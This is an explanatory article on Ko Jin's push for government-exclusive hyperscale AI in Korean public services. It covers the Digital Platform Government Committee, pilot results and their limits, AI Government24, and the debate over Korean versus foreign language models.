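# Ko Jin on hyperscale AI and large language models in Korean public services

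## Who is Ko Jin, and what did he want AI to do for government?

Ko Jin (고진) is a South Korean technology entrepreneur who chaired the Presidential Committee on the Digital Platform Government from 2022 to 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol created the Committee to plan the Digital Platform Government, a programme to connect public data and systems on one platform for citizens, companies and the state. As chairman, Ko argued for a "government-exclusive hyperscale AI", his term for private Korean AI models trained on government data in a secure environment to assist officials and answer citizens. English-language sources spell his name Ko Jin, Koh Jean or Go Jin. He is not the lawmaker Ko Dong-jin.

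Hyperscale AI (초거대 AI) is the Korean policy term for very large AI models, which the press also translates as "super-large" or "ultra-large" AI. It mainly refers to large language models (LLMs), which learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. By repeating that prediction, an LLM can draft a letter, summarise a report or answer a question in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made the technology famous. Ko emphasised government data because a general model cannot reliably answer a question about, say, an unpublished ministry guideline unless someone trains it further on that text or supplies the text with the question.

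### From business to the chair

Ko came to the post from industry. When Yoon appointed him on 29 July 2022, the reporter Lee wrote in *President Appoints 'Go Jin', Son of Go Gun, as Chair* that Ko had a degree in electronic engineering from Seoul National University and a doctorate in computer engineering from Syracuse University, and had founded Barovision, a wireless internet company, in 1994. *Dr. Jean Koh*, a February 2024 speaker biography from the World Governments Summit, describes Barovision as a leader in Korean video compression and adds that Ko was chief executive and chief technology officer of Galaxia Communications, an electronic payments firm. He had also sat on the presidential committee for the "fourth industrial revolution" from 2017 to 2019.

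He also had connections. His father is the former prime minister Ko Gun, and Lee noted that Ko Jin was a year behind Yoon at the same elementary school. Earlier in 2022 he had led the Digital Platform Government task force in Yoon's transition team, so he took charge of a programme he had helped to shape.

Ko's chairmanship ended between 15 March 2024, when he spoke as chairman at a G7 ministers' meeting in Trento, Italy, and 26 September 2024. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) and The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"* both listed him as "former Chairman" on the later date. The Committee's private members served two-year terms, so a term that began in the summer of 2022 would have ended in the summer of 2024, between those dates.

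On the same day in September, Yoon launched a National AI Committee, which he chaired, and made Ko head of its industry and public subcommittee. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, reorganised the committee a year later. The Cabinet approved the reorganisation on 2 September 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025).

### What the Committee could and could not do

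The Committee began work on 2 September 2022 with 23 members. Nineteen, including Ko, were private experts. The other four were the ministers of finance, science and the interior, and the head of the Personal Information Protection Commission. Many of the private members worked for companies with a direct interest in the subject. According to Cha's *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launches Today*, the head of an AI laboratory at Naver, Korea's largest internet company, chaired the subcommittee on AI and data, and executives from Kakao Healthcare and the telecoms company KT sat on it.

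The Committee was legally an advisory body, but Yoon wanted more from it. At the launch he compared the undertaking to Kennedy's Moon programme, as Lee reported in *Digital Platform Government Committee Launched*. According to Cha's *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launched*, Ryu Je-myung, the official who ran the Committee's preparatory team, told reporters that the president considered it "not merely advisory in practice" and had asked members to tell him directly about any obstacle. Ko said the same day that the Committee would plan, coordinate and evaluate major projects and report to the Cabinet every quarter.

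The Committee lacked legal control over digital projects. The OECD's *Strengthening governance, investment, and skills for digital government*, a chapter in a review of Korea, describes it as a co-ordination body and identifies the Ministry of the Interior and Safety as the institution that ranks digital investments, approves projects and funds them. Other ministries must consult that ministry before they start a digital project. Ko could therefore set a direction and use the president's authority, but he had to bargain with the ministries that owned the data. In his May 2023 interview for The Asia Business Daily's *Go Jin, Chairperson of the Diplejeong Committee* ("Diplejeong" is a Korean abbreviation of the programme's name), he brought out a stack of hundreds of A3 sheets that recorded his negotiations with each ministry.

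The Committee announced 926.2 billion won of related spending for the 2024 budget, more than double the year before, after a review of 1.4 trillion won in requests from 20 ministries. The National Assembly had the final say, and The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Government Shows Commitment to Digital Transformation* quotes Ko as promising to press the Assembly for more money.

### The argument from success

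In January 2023, Ko explained his reasoning in *Korea's new innovation strategy*, an article for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting that he signed Koh Jean. He began with Korea's successes. The country had ranked between first and third in the United Nations' E-Government Development Index since 2010, and he considered its online services for tax (Home Tax), employment (WorkNet) and welfare (Bokjiro) among the best in the world.

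From the 2000s onward, most Korean ministries had their own affiliated organisations develop and upgrade their systems. Each system improved, but connecting them became harder. Someone who loses a job may need unemployment benefit from one ministry and emergency support from another, and must deal with two separate services even if both websites are excellent. Meanwhile, Ko argued, private platforms had accustomed people to services tailored to them, and the pandemic had raised expectations of government further, so twenty years of success did not guarantee success in the next twenty.

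The OECD describes the same fragmentation, but its passage cites a 2023 World Economic Forum piece that appears to be by Ko, so it provides little independent support for his diagnosis.

Ko wanted the government to link its existing systems first and then design new shared infrastructure. It would bring in the private sector's cloud computing, big data and hyperscale AI only "in the last stage." He also wanted the state to open most of its data to companies through APIs, standard interfaces that let one program request data or functions from another, and to abolish rules that stood in the way. Cloud computing would lower costs because agencies would pay a subscription based on use instead of building and running their own systems.

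About two weeks later, on 31 January 2023, Ko took a more urgent tone when he presented the Committee's blueprint to the press in Seoul. Kang recorded the speech in *Go Jin, Chair of the Digital Platform Government Committee*. Ko said that digital technologies such as AI, "represented recently by ChatGPT", were moving so fast that it was hard to keep up, and that major countries and companies were using them to compete for global dominance. He said the Korean government therefore had to change the way it worked.

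The January article does not mention ChatGPT, and the Committee was already at work before OpenAI released it. ChatGPT gave Ko a reason to hurry that every journalist in the room would have recognised. It gave less support to the rest of his argument, because fast progress in chatbots does not show that a chatbot is what a ministry needs when the law stops it from reading another ministry's files.

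Ko told the same briefing that individual ministries' laws forbid them to use data beyond the project it was collected for, with some exceptions. He thought the government could apply those exceptions more widely because strong penalties for leaks already existed, and he called legal and institutional reform a priority. The Committee was then assessing the feasibility of about 140 candidate tasks. It presented the resulting strategy to Yoon on 14 April.

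### What citizens and officials would get

The most specific promise was a "Benefit Notifier". Ko told The Asia Business Daily that AI would analyse a person's circumstances and eligibility and recommend services unprompted, whereas people normally have to find out that a benefit exists before applying for it. Out of about 10,000 benefit services, the Committee gave priority to 1,021 from central government. In the newspaper's example, an imaginary Mr Kim loses his job and receives a message pointing him to job-seeking benefits from the labour ministry and emergency livelihood support from the welfare ministry.

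In its June 2023 slides, *Starting the Journey to Digital Platform Government*, the Presidential Committee on DPG promised all 1,021 notices by 2026, along with 1,500 types of public service in one place and a single login.

Most of the difficulty in such a service is in combining records from different agencies. One agency has a record that Mr Kim is out of work, and another holds the rules for emergency support. Once the data are combined, ordinary software can do much of the matching. Ko described the notifier as AI, but in the same interview he separately described the government-exclusive hyperscale AI as an aid to officials who prepare documents, handle civil complaints and deliver welfare. He planned to introduce the hyperscale AI in two phases, starting with public documents.

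In the January article, Ko also promised that data analysis would take precedence over "practices and experiences" in policymaking. He repeated the point that June in a column for *DT Quarterly*, an online industry magazine. According to Daum's *Korea to introduce hyper-scale AI for government administrative services* (2023), he wrote that the government would seek key policies on people's livelihoods "through data analysis based on objective facts". The Committee's slides present data analysis as a requirement for ministries' policy decisions. Such analysis could show, for example, how many eligible people never claim a benefit, but how generous the benefit should be is a political choice that more data will not settle.

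In March 2024, Ko told the G7 meeting in Trento that the government's ultimate goal was to "solve everything the people want with just one search bar", similar to the box where users type requests to an AI system. The Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Go Jin* reports that he presented the government-exclusive AI as the way to achieve this and cited early pilot results.

A language model would have to do much more for the search bar than for the notifier. People would describe their needs in their own words, often vaguely, and the system would have to work out which rule or service applied before any agency could act. Citizens would also use the technology directly. In his May 2023 interview, Ko had spoken of the models mainly as help for civil servants, though the Committee's slides from the following month already included a pilot of a conversational bot for public services. In Trento he described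 the search bar as an eventual goal, and the 2026 targets were for the more modest services.

### The DPG Hub and the two trillion won

Both the notices and the search bar needed one agency's system to be able to read another's records. The DPG Hub was meant to allow this by linking separate government systems with private data, services and AI models. Song Ho-cheol, an executive at the software company Douzone Bizon, was leading the project and also sat on the Committee's infrastructure subcommittee. He said in a news story carried by Daum that the government ran about 17,000 separate systems and that the Hub would connect them all. In September 2023 the Committee counted 13,276 public-sector "information resources" that it wanted to convert to cloud technology by 2030, though this figure may not measure the same thing as Song's.

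Companies could access government data through the Hub's APIs and build on it. Ko gave the example of a start-up that combines police traffic data with navigation companies' data on driving habits to offer each driver a safer route. The Presidential Committee on DPG also planned reusable building blocks for public services, a testbed for start-ups, a marketplace, and infrastructure for running hyperscale AI. The models were one part of this plan, and the choice of suppliers for them became a separate dispute.

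Ko's interviewer described a small example of what connection would change. Korean courts keep the records behind family relation certificates, and they had been passing the certificates to the executive branch as PDF files. Officials at community centres and district offices typed in the key details by hand. Under the plan, the courts would share the underlying data, and a mother applying for postnatal help would no longer have to collect a certificate from one public office and hand it to another.

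Ko's best-known forecast was that the Hub would end document submissions for administrative services by 2026 and save up to 2 trillion won a year, about $1.54 billion at the time. The Committee's slides give the same figure for "zero required documents", but without "up to" or "a year", and they don't show how it was calculated.

The 2 trillion won in savings was to come from shared data, which makes the paper certificate unnecessary with or without an LLM, so the figure is not an estimate of what language models would save. Hyperscale AI was also a small part of the proposed 2024 budget. According to The Asia Business Daily, the budget set aside 11 billion won for services that use it, a little over one per cent of the total, and 75.8 billion won to move government systems to the cloud.

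## How was the government's AI to be introduced, and what did the pilots show?

In May 2023 an interviewer from The Asia Business Daily told Ko that the government's adoption of hyperscale AI was "still not tangible". He answered with a two-phase plan. In phase one, private companies' models would learn from public government documents, and officials would use them to draft press releases and speeches. In phase two, the models would also learn from internal data, including unpublished administrative documents, inside a separate secured area. Only then would the government use them in services for citizens. Ko expected this further training, or fine-tuning, to make the models more reliable and remove bias. He gave no dates for either phase.

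### A press release and a welfare enquiry

An invented example shows how much changes between the phases. Suppose the welfare ministry raises an emergency heating allowance. In phase one, a press officer asks the model for a draft announcement. The model has learned from years of published releases, so the layout and tone are right, but the draft gives the wrong closing date for applications. The press officer, who has the minister's decision to hand, sees the error and corrects it in a minute.

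In phase two, a woman who has just lost her job asks a government chatbot whether she qualifies. The announcement may not contain the answer, which depends on an internal guideline about whether severance pay counts as income. The chatbot wrongly tells her she doesn't qualify. She cannot see the guideline, so she never applies and goes without the money all winter. The ministry may never find out, because it has no application to review.

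Good results with press releases would therefore be weak evidence that the welfare service was safe, because a press officer catches the errors in a press release and no one would do that for the woman.

A fine-tuned model can also become outdated. Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside a model that determine which word comes next, but it does not store the guideline as a document the model can look up. If the ministry changes its income rule in January, a model fine-tuned in December may keep giving the old answer. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a current collection of documents and passes the relevant text to the model with the question. In the interview, Ko spoke only of training, but the shared platform the government later built supplies data for both methods.

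### The 2023 support programme

The first pilots were more modest than either phase. In June 2023 the Science Ministry and the National Information Society Agency (NIA), the public body that runs many of Korea's government AI projects, chose four Korean suppliers: Naver, KT, Maum AI and VAIV Company. According to KED Global's *KT, Naver chosen as suppliers of S.Korea's hyperscale AI project* (2023), participants could compare the suppliers' models before choosing one. The state would pay for training, consulting and use of the AI platforms.

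The Committee and the ministry announced the start of the programme in July. In *Naver, KT, Maum AI to help state-run agencies, SMEs use AI services*, Baek counted 44 public agencies and 81 small and medium-sized firms, a total of 125 participants and one more than KED Global had reported. The planned uses included document summaries, tools for urban railway managers and assistants for call-centre staff who handle complaints.

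Almost two-thirds of the participants were private firms, so the programme was industrial policy as much as administrative reform. Its 2023 budget was 2 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DIP Jungwi and Ministry of Science and ICT Announce Support Project*. That is 16 million won (about $12,000) per participant, enough for subscriptions, advice and perhaps a simple prototype, but not for a language model trained on the state's documents.

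In January 2023, Yoon told officials to look for ways to use ChatGPT in their work, saying it had written him an excellent New Year's address. Ten months later, The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon's Directive to Utilize Generative AI in Public Sector* found few cases of generative AI in public work. It named one exception, ChatGyeongbuk, a policy-support chatbot from a regional research institute. Ministries were worried about leaks, wrong answers and cost.

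The programme had started in July, so October was too early to judge it. By then, Japan's government had already agreed to pay Microsoft about 2.5 billion won a year for ChatGPT, more than Korea's entire support budget. It planned to use the system to draft parliamentary answers and prepare minutes, the sort of office work that Ko had put in phase one.

The same article reported that NIA advised starting with tasks in which AI would save a lot of time and money and improve service. The agency considered generative AI unsuitable for answering questions that involve a complainant's personal or sensitive information, or that require a figure instead of a conversational reply. The heating-allowance enquiry involves personal information, and it would also require a figure if the woman asked how much she would get. NIA was judging the technology of 2023, and Ko had left citizens' services until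 last, but NIA's advice ruled out much of what phase two was meant to do.

### One hundred services for 11 billion won

In September 2023, the Committee announced a larger effort to help public bodies develop 100 services with private hyperscale AI in 2024. The budget was 11 billion won, a figure the Committee and the Science Ministry repeated when they called for applications in April 2024. An Asia Business Daily article gave this figure but also put the budget at 10 billion won in its opening paragraph. That amount was for a separate project on digital twins, virtual copies of real places used to run simulations. The 24 billion won that Jeong reported in KED Global that August was for a different Science Ministry project that had begun in 2022.

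The 11 billion won was more than five times the 2023 budget, but it averaged only 110 million won, or about $85,000, per service. At the start of the year, Ko had promised to carry out core projects without delay so that citizens could "feel the changes" in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Apply for Civil Complaints Without Documents*. Applications for the AI money opened on 15 April, leaving participants only about eight months to build a service and put it into use before the end of the year.

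Outsiders would struggle to count how many of the 100 services reached the public. The OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation* points out that Korea has no complete, up-to-date public register of government AI projects, and that agencies do not have to publish theirs.

### Shorter waits, but for what answers?

Ko gave his only known results on 15 March 2024, at the G7 meeting in Trento. He said the government had recently confirmed that using AI for civil complaint consultations cut citizens' waiting time by 14.5% and improved officials' efficiency by 10%. The Asia Business Daily reported the figures without naming the pilot or giving its size, and no published account of its design is known.

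These results cannot have come from the 100 services, because applications for those services opened a month later. They more likely came from the 2023 programme, since it included assistants for complaint call centres, but that is a guess.

The gains are small enough to be believable, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how the pilots were designed. A 14.5% cut in "waiting time" could mean 87 seconds off a ten-minute hold or about a day and a half off a ten-day wait for a written reply. "Efficiency" could mean cases closed per hour or officials' own impression of how much the tool helped.

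Complaints rise and fall over the year, so a before-and-after comparison could show a drop that the AI didn't cause. A better test would give the assistant to some randomly chosen teams and compare them with the rest over the same weeks. It would also need enough staff and cases to rule out chance.

Neither percentage measures whether the answers were correct. An assistant that gives quick, confident but wrong answers can still shorten the queue and help officials close more cases. Some callers will discover the mistake and call again, but others will give up a benefit they were entitled to. Finding those errors requires checking a sample of answers against the rules.

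The National Tax Service offered a clearer measure two months later, when it introduced AI telephone advice for the May 2024 income tax season. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Provides Tax Consultation"... Simultaneous Phone Support for 1,250 People*, the call success rate rose from 26% to 98%. Calls fell from 2.12 million the previous May to 1.45 million, which the newspaper attributed to fewer people redialling. The success rate seems to count calls that reached an adviser, human or AI, so a caller who got bad tax advice would still count as a success. More broadly, Bizhankook's *Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs* reports that companies and public institutions advertise shorter waits from AI call centres, but critics say callers' experience does not match those claims.

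### What officials use now

By 2025 AI was common in Korean government, but much of the generative AI was still being tested. The OECD found that eight of 13 public institutions it surveyed used AI in their internal operations, and eight used it for public services and policymaking. Those counts cover every type of AI. One of the OECD's main examples, a flood-warning network, predicts river levels with a neural network unrelated to chatbots. Korea also ranked first of 33 countries for government "AI-maturity" in 2023, scoring 0.89 out of 1 against an average of 0.53. That same year, reporters could find hardly any generative AI in its public services. The index counts strategies and oversight bodies as well as actual use.

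The OECD's examples of language models are mostly tools for specialists. One summarises statements from employers and employees for labour inspectors. Another helps patent examiners search for similar patents and find grounds for rejection. A third, for officials who write procurement documents, reportedly cut preparation time by 70% with 99.9% accuracy in regulatory compliance. The accuracy figure comes from a survey of governments, and the OECD does not explain how it was measured.

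In March 2025, almost two years after Ko described his phases, NIA executive Yoo Jae-sin was more cautious at a meeting of digital-government officials in Singapore. Thian reports in *South Korea's quest to move from Digital Platform Government to AI Government* that Yoo presented the procurement, patent and labour tools among the government's emerging uses of AI and acknowledged that many such uses were still proofs of concept.

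Individual officials seem to have adopted AI faster than their institutions. In a survey of Gwangju city employees that spring, 47.7% of respondents already used generative AI in their work, according to smartcity.go.kr's *Gwangju City, Survey on Employee Generative AI Utilization… 47.7% Job Application Rate* (2025). AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, so the share among all staff could be lower.

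NIA opted for a shared platform so that each agency would not have to build its own. Slides by NIA's Lim (2025) describe common AI models, training data and computing resources for civil servants. In 장's (2026) interview for the technology site ZDNet Korea, *'NIA 수장' 김형철 "AI 정부 하나로 연결…'OO24' 찾아다니는 시대 끝낼 것*, NIA's president Kim Hyung-chul said about 98,000 officials had signed up by August 2026. The number of regular users may be much smaller. The platform runs inside the government's administrative network. It can offer about 30 models, ten of which were in service, and officials use it to draft documents and search laws and administrative information.

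This combines Ko's two phases. Officials do the office work he had planned for phase one, inside the kind of protected environment he had reserved for phase two.

A second system, On-AI, helps officials review laws and draft reports. The government planned to extend it to 47 central ministries by December 2026, according to *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 'AI국민비서' 도입* (박, 2026), a broadcaster's report on the government's new AI strategy. NIA was also running 12 public AI projects and expected their first results at the end of the year. Kim said the agency would judge them by working time saved, errors reduced and what citizens noticed, then extend the successful ones to other ministries and local governments. The results Ko gave in Trento did not cover errors.

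### How close is the single search bar?

The Committee's integrated portal was due by 2026. In August 2023 the government allotted 34.4 billion won to a platform with a single login for four large services: Government24 (the main portal for certificates and applications) and the tax, welfare and employment sites. The Asia Business Daily's *Login Improvements for Government24, HomeTax, and Bokjiro* gives the figure.

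In the summary of its review, the OECD credits the Digital Platform Government and Government24 with bringing more than 1,500 services onto centralised platforms. Kim, however, told ZDNet Korea in August 2026 that people still had to find the right agency and service for each task. These accounts can both be true, since a portal may list many services and still leave visitors to work out which one to use.

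The nearest thing to Ko's search bar is AI Government24, which the Interior Ministry began piloting on 9 March 2026. A person can type "I moved house" instead of the official name of a procedure, and the system recommends a service and links to the application. The ministry published results in June, which 한 (2026), in *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지…행안부, 'AI정부24' 연말 고도화*, reported in detail:

| Measure, first three months or so | Result |
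|---|---|
| Cumulative users | 28.48 million |
| Queries | 30.46 million |
| Queries in keywords | 93% |
| Queries in ordinary sentences | 7% |
| Recommendations that led to the application stage | 54.9% |
| Users who left while waiting for a reply | 18.7% |

There were many users, but they made only 1.07 queries each on average. Most evidently typed the name of a service into a search box and asked nothing more. People looking for a specific certificate often gave up if the reply took six seconds or more, while those exploring welfare benefits were more patient.

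Even so, 7% of the total is about 2.1 million ordinary-language questions, and the share was higher among people in their teens or younger (10.8%) and those aged 60 and over (8.7%). One person wrote, with a typing error, that they were 70, lived alone and wanted to know about government benefits. The system suggested a care service and a jobs programme for older people. Answering this question comes close to phase two, but is easier than handling the heating-allowance enquiry because the system suggested services without deciding whether the person qualified. The system also relies on data about official procedures and public services, and the ministry did not mention internal documents.

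The ministry designed the system to decline questions that match the official data poorly, and reported no accuracy rate. The 54.9% is a sign that people found many of the recommendations useful, but some people may have applied for the wrong thing.

From the end of 2026, the ministry intends to let people obtain common documents, such as resident registration certificates, by talking to an AI agent and verifying their identity. A separate project, "AI for All", is due to deliver a national AI platform with agents for certificates and welfare applications by the same date, according to *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026). In 2027, a year after the Committee's target for the integrated portal, an "AI secretary" is due to bring together Government24, the Benefit Notifier and the government's existing notification service.

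Kim sees the data as the main obstacle. Agencies still use different formats, terms and methods of access, so an AI agent cannot easily find a record or connect it with another agency's. He told ZDNet Korea that the gap between this and the goal worried him most.

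## Why did the plan rely on Korean models?

In June 2023, a diagram of the DPG Hub, the planned link between government systems and private AI, listed four Korean suppliers of hyperscale AI: Naver, SK Telecom, LG Electronics and Kakao Brain, the AI arm of the internet company Kakao. An earlier list had included OpenAI and Google. According to Daum, they were removed because of concerns about using foreign models in a government project.

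The article does not attribute this reason to Ko or identify anyone who had the concerns. Readers could easily take the reason as Ko's own because the article was about his column in *DT Quarterly*.

Ko is not known to have spoken publicly against foreign models. He said in a May 2023 interview, The Asia Business Daily's *Go Jin, Chairperson of the Diplejeong Committee*, that the government's AI would combine "government data and private sector technology". In Trento the following year, he spoke of "private AI" in a secure environment, according to The Asia Business Daily. Taken literally, either description would fit an American model on a secure Korean server. President Yoon was not hostile to OpenAI either. A photograph in The Asia Business Daily shows him receiving its chief executive, Sam Altman, at the presidential office in the same month that Daum reported the company's removal.

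### Advice from the suppliers

The Committee's choice of advisers is more revealing. Its public AI task force, led by Ha Jung-woo of Naver, first met in June 2023. It brought officials together with Ha and experts from three other Korean companies: Bae Soon-min of KT, Sung Seok-ham of SK Telecom and Choi Dong-jin of Kakao. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Platform Government Committee Holds 'Supermassive Public AI TF Meeting'*, one of the task force's jobs was to work out how private AI infrastructure could connect to a separate, secure area and learn from internal government data.

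Ha also chaired the Committee's subcommittee on AI and data. The title page of his April 2024 slides, *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* (하, 2024), lists both government roles below his Naver jobs.

Consulting the suppliers was practical because few people in Korea had built a large language model, and many of them worked for these companies. The task force also did not choose the suppliers for the 2023 support programme. Still, its company experts all came from Korean suppliers, so it was unlikely to recommend OpenAI.

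On 29 June, Ko attended the launch of the Hyperscale AI Promotion Council at Naver's headquarters. The Korea Software Industry Association had set up the council for 105 Korean companies, with Naver Cloud and LG AI Research as co-chairs. Naver's announcement, which did not quote Ko, promised to "maintain the AI sovereignty" of the country. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, also attended, and later took charge of the policy within government as science minister.

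Ko also promoted Korean models abroad. In September 2023, he briefed senior officials in Sharjah, United Arab Emirates, on Korean LLMs and the government's AI project and explored cooperation with Korean companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dipuljeong Gojin Chairman Emphasizes 'Government Role in the AI Era' in UAE*.

### Secrecy, industry and independence

People favoured Korean models for different reasons. Ko and his Committee argued that unpublished documents should stay in a protected area to keep them secret. This argument concerns where a model runs rather than who built it. But in 2023, anyone who used ChatGPT sent their text to servers that OpenAI or Microsoft controlled, whereas a Korean supplier could offer to work inside the government's own secure area.

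Ko was most explicit about industry. He called his column "Digital Platform Government, Korea's National Strategic Industry". In December 2023 he told an awards ceremony that the government was "actively working to nurture AI companies", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Gojin* (2023). Baek reported that the Committee and the Science Ministry had likewise presented the support programme as a way to revitalise the domestic AI ecosystem.

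Ha went further at a National Assembly forum on AI sovereignty that year, where he said he wanted public-sector AI to become an export industry in its own right. The Asia Business Daily's *Targeted Support Measures Needed to Secure Competitiveness in Supermassive AI* also quotes Kim Jin-woo, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, who warned that defending the home market would not be enough.

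Ha made the argument for independence on Naver's behalf in May 2023, a few weeks before the task force met. If Korea became "technologically dependent" on Microsoft and Google, he said, even the state would find it hard to manage them. He gave the example of app stores, where developers' fees rose after Google came to dominate. The Asia Business Daily (2023) also reported his claim that using an English-based model in Korean cost 4.5 times as much. This is probably because AI companies charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and models built around English tended to split Korean into more tokens. A foreign developer can reduce that cost by changing how its model divides Korean text, so the cost argument was weaker than the one about dependence.

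These aims can lead to different choices of model. Suppose a ministry with a confidential draft budget can use either a Korean model on the supplier's servers or an American model on the ministry's own servers. An official worried about secrecy would choose the American model, while one who wanted to support Korean industry would choose the Korean one. An official worried about dependence would need to know whether the American company could switch its model off.

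### A national model

In March 2024 the Committee confirmed that it was discussing a national LLM, a Korean government equivalent of GPT, with companies including Naver and SK Telecom. The model would learn from laws, regulations, presidential speeches and ministry briefings, and answer citizens through a single portal. The Committee hoped to finish introducing it in 2025. These details, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *National LLM to Be Developed by 2025*, come from unnamed Committee officials, not from Ko.

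The model would also help when officials changed jobs. Korean officials often move every two or three years, and a company seeking a regulatory change then has to explain its case again from the beginning. One of the officials said the model could handle the handover automatically, using records of earlier requests and reviews.

The newspaper raised the concern that the government might have to hand sensitive documents to private companies. Korean courts have jurisdiction over Korean suppliers, which helps after a leak, but choosing a Korean supplier does not prevent an employee from copying a file.

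A Korean supplier can also become hard to replace. Suppose a ministry spends a year fine-tuning Naver's model on its guidelines. If Naver then raises its price, the ministry can take its documents to SK Telecom, but it would have to pay for the training again. The plan increased this risk because it relied on private investment and close partnership, and the government was considering a public-private partnership instead of an ordinary tender. That August, Kim Myung-joo, who headed an AI ethics association, argued in The Asia Business Daily's *Niche Strategy Is the Solution to Capital Disadvantage* for supporting a consortium instead of particular companies.

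Cost was another objection. The government could avoid giving documents to a supplier by building its own model, but in October 2023 The Asia Business Daily had described the cost of doing so as "astronomical".

According to MLex (2025), the government eventually settled on the shared platform for officials, which it announced in November 2025. A ministry that dislikes one model can try another, so it depends less on any single developer.

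### OpenAI and Google return

In March 2025, NIA's Yoo Jae-sin told the meeting in Singapore that government departments could use only South Korean LLMs and AI platforms. He cited National Intelligence Service guidelines, Thian reported in *GovMesh Digest*. But by April 2026, Naver Cloud was telling officials that it had added major foreign models to the shared platform, according to DigitalToday.

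That October, an opposition lawmaker's office obtained the full list from the Science Ministry. Two Korean companies run the platform, and 서 (2026), in *'삼성SDS 5종·네이버클라우드 6종'⋯정부 '공무원용 AI' LLM 모델 살펴보니*, published the models that each provides:

| Operator | Korean models | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung SDS | Upstage's Solar Open2, Samsung LLM | Google's Gemma 4 Vision, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama 3.3 |
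| Naver Cloud | Naver's HCX-GOV-Think, LG's K-EXAONE | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, two models based on Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS |

GPT-OSS appears twice in the list, so officials have ten different models, six of them foreign. Four of those six are from OpenAI or Google, or are built on their models. Both companies came off the Hub diagram in 2023. The list does not show how often officials use each model, so Korean models could still account for most of the use.

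The change is less reckless than it may look because GPT-OSS is an open-weight model. OpenAI has published the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers without sending questions or documents to OpenAI.

In a column for Herald Business in early 2026, Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued against Korea's spending on a national model, writing that running open models locally "mostly negates" the national security case. She agreed that Korea needed a model that understood its language, laws and culture, but thought a small Korean model, used alongside open foreign ones, would be much cheaper. Her argument works well for secrecy but less well for independence, because a downloaded model would keep running if its developer cut Korea off but would slowly fall behind newer ones.

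서 also quotes an industry source who favours Korean models but considers it unrealistic to replace the foreign ones immediately.

### The contest to build a Korean model

The government has been trying to close that gap. Its action plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), makes securing AI models one of 12 strategic fields. Its main effort is a competition that began in 2025 with a target of about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

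Naver Cloud and NC AI, the AI subsidiary of the games company NCSoft, were out of the competition by early 2026. The result was awkward for Naver Cloud, whose executive had led Ko's task force. Around that time, developers were arguing about how independent a "Korean" model had to be. A senior official conceded that a completely independent model would be difficult to create, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy*. Naver still runs half of the officials' platform despite its elimination.

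In August 2026 the Science Ministry eliminated a start-up, Motif Technologies, from the national AI model project and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several AI tests, with 47 against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, as Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

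Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and the ministry said Motif had done less well on usability. Usability is a reasonable criterion for public services, because a model that excels at mathematics can still write a confusing letter about housing benefit. But the ministry would not publish the companies' individual scores, so outsiders cannot check whether it judged usability well.

The ministry valued the computing support for the three remaining teams at about 120 billion won for six months, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). That is almost 11 times the 2024 budget for all 100 public services, but far too little to match the leading American companies. Bae, who was science minister by then, said in July that each developer was receiving the equivalent of roughly 500 to 735 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. A model in the class of Anthropic's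 Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, and the hardware alone would cost 3.5 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*.

The government now plans to spend 4.7 trillion won on a separate programme for frontier models, which are among the world's most capable, starting in March 2027. The existing competition will continue, with two winners due in February, but Bae has described a more modest aim for it, which is to bring the Korean models closer to the open-weight models in use worldwide. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), the Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob questions whether the competition is still necessary. He expects public institutions to use a Korean frontier model if the country produces one.

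### Who can switch it off?

The preference for Korean models is much stronger in "AI for All", the free service for the public. At least half of its models must meet the government's standard for independent Korean models, another 30% must be Korean models from other companies, and foreign models may make up no more than 20%. Even within that 20%, companies may use a foreign model only where no Korean one can replace it, according to 박 (2026) in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로*.

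According to Kim and Han, Bae said in July that the plan relied on Korean models because foreign companies might raise their prices or restrict access, and because Korean models would improve as more citizens used them. Ha had made these arguments about independence and industry in 2023. Citizens will type personal details into the service, but secrecy alone would not explain the choice, because officials handle confidential state documents and six of the ten models on their platform are foreign.

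In August the government chose groups led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT to build the service. Naver reportedly decided not to apply (서, 2026, *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참*). In late November, the head of the agency running the project said the service would start as a chatbot and would not include agents until 2027 (최, 2026, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"*).

Ha had meanwhile moved from Naver into government. He served as the country's first presidential AI secretary, then ran unsuccessfully for parliament. In August 2026 he returned as standing vice chairman of President Lee Jae Myung's AI council. At his first press conference, he noted that the United States had placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June and warned that such controls could return at any time. The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* reports that he wanted Korea to keep the ability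 to make frontier models, but also wanted a review of whether the national competition was still viable.

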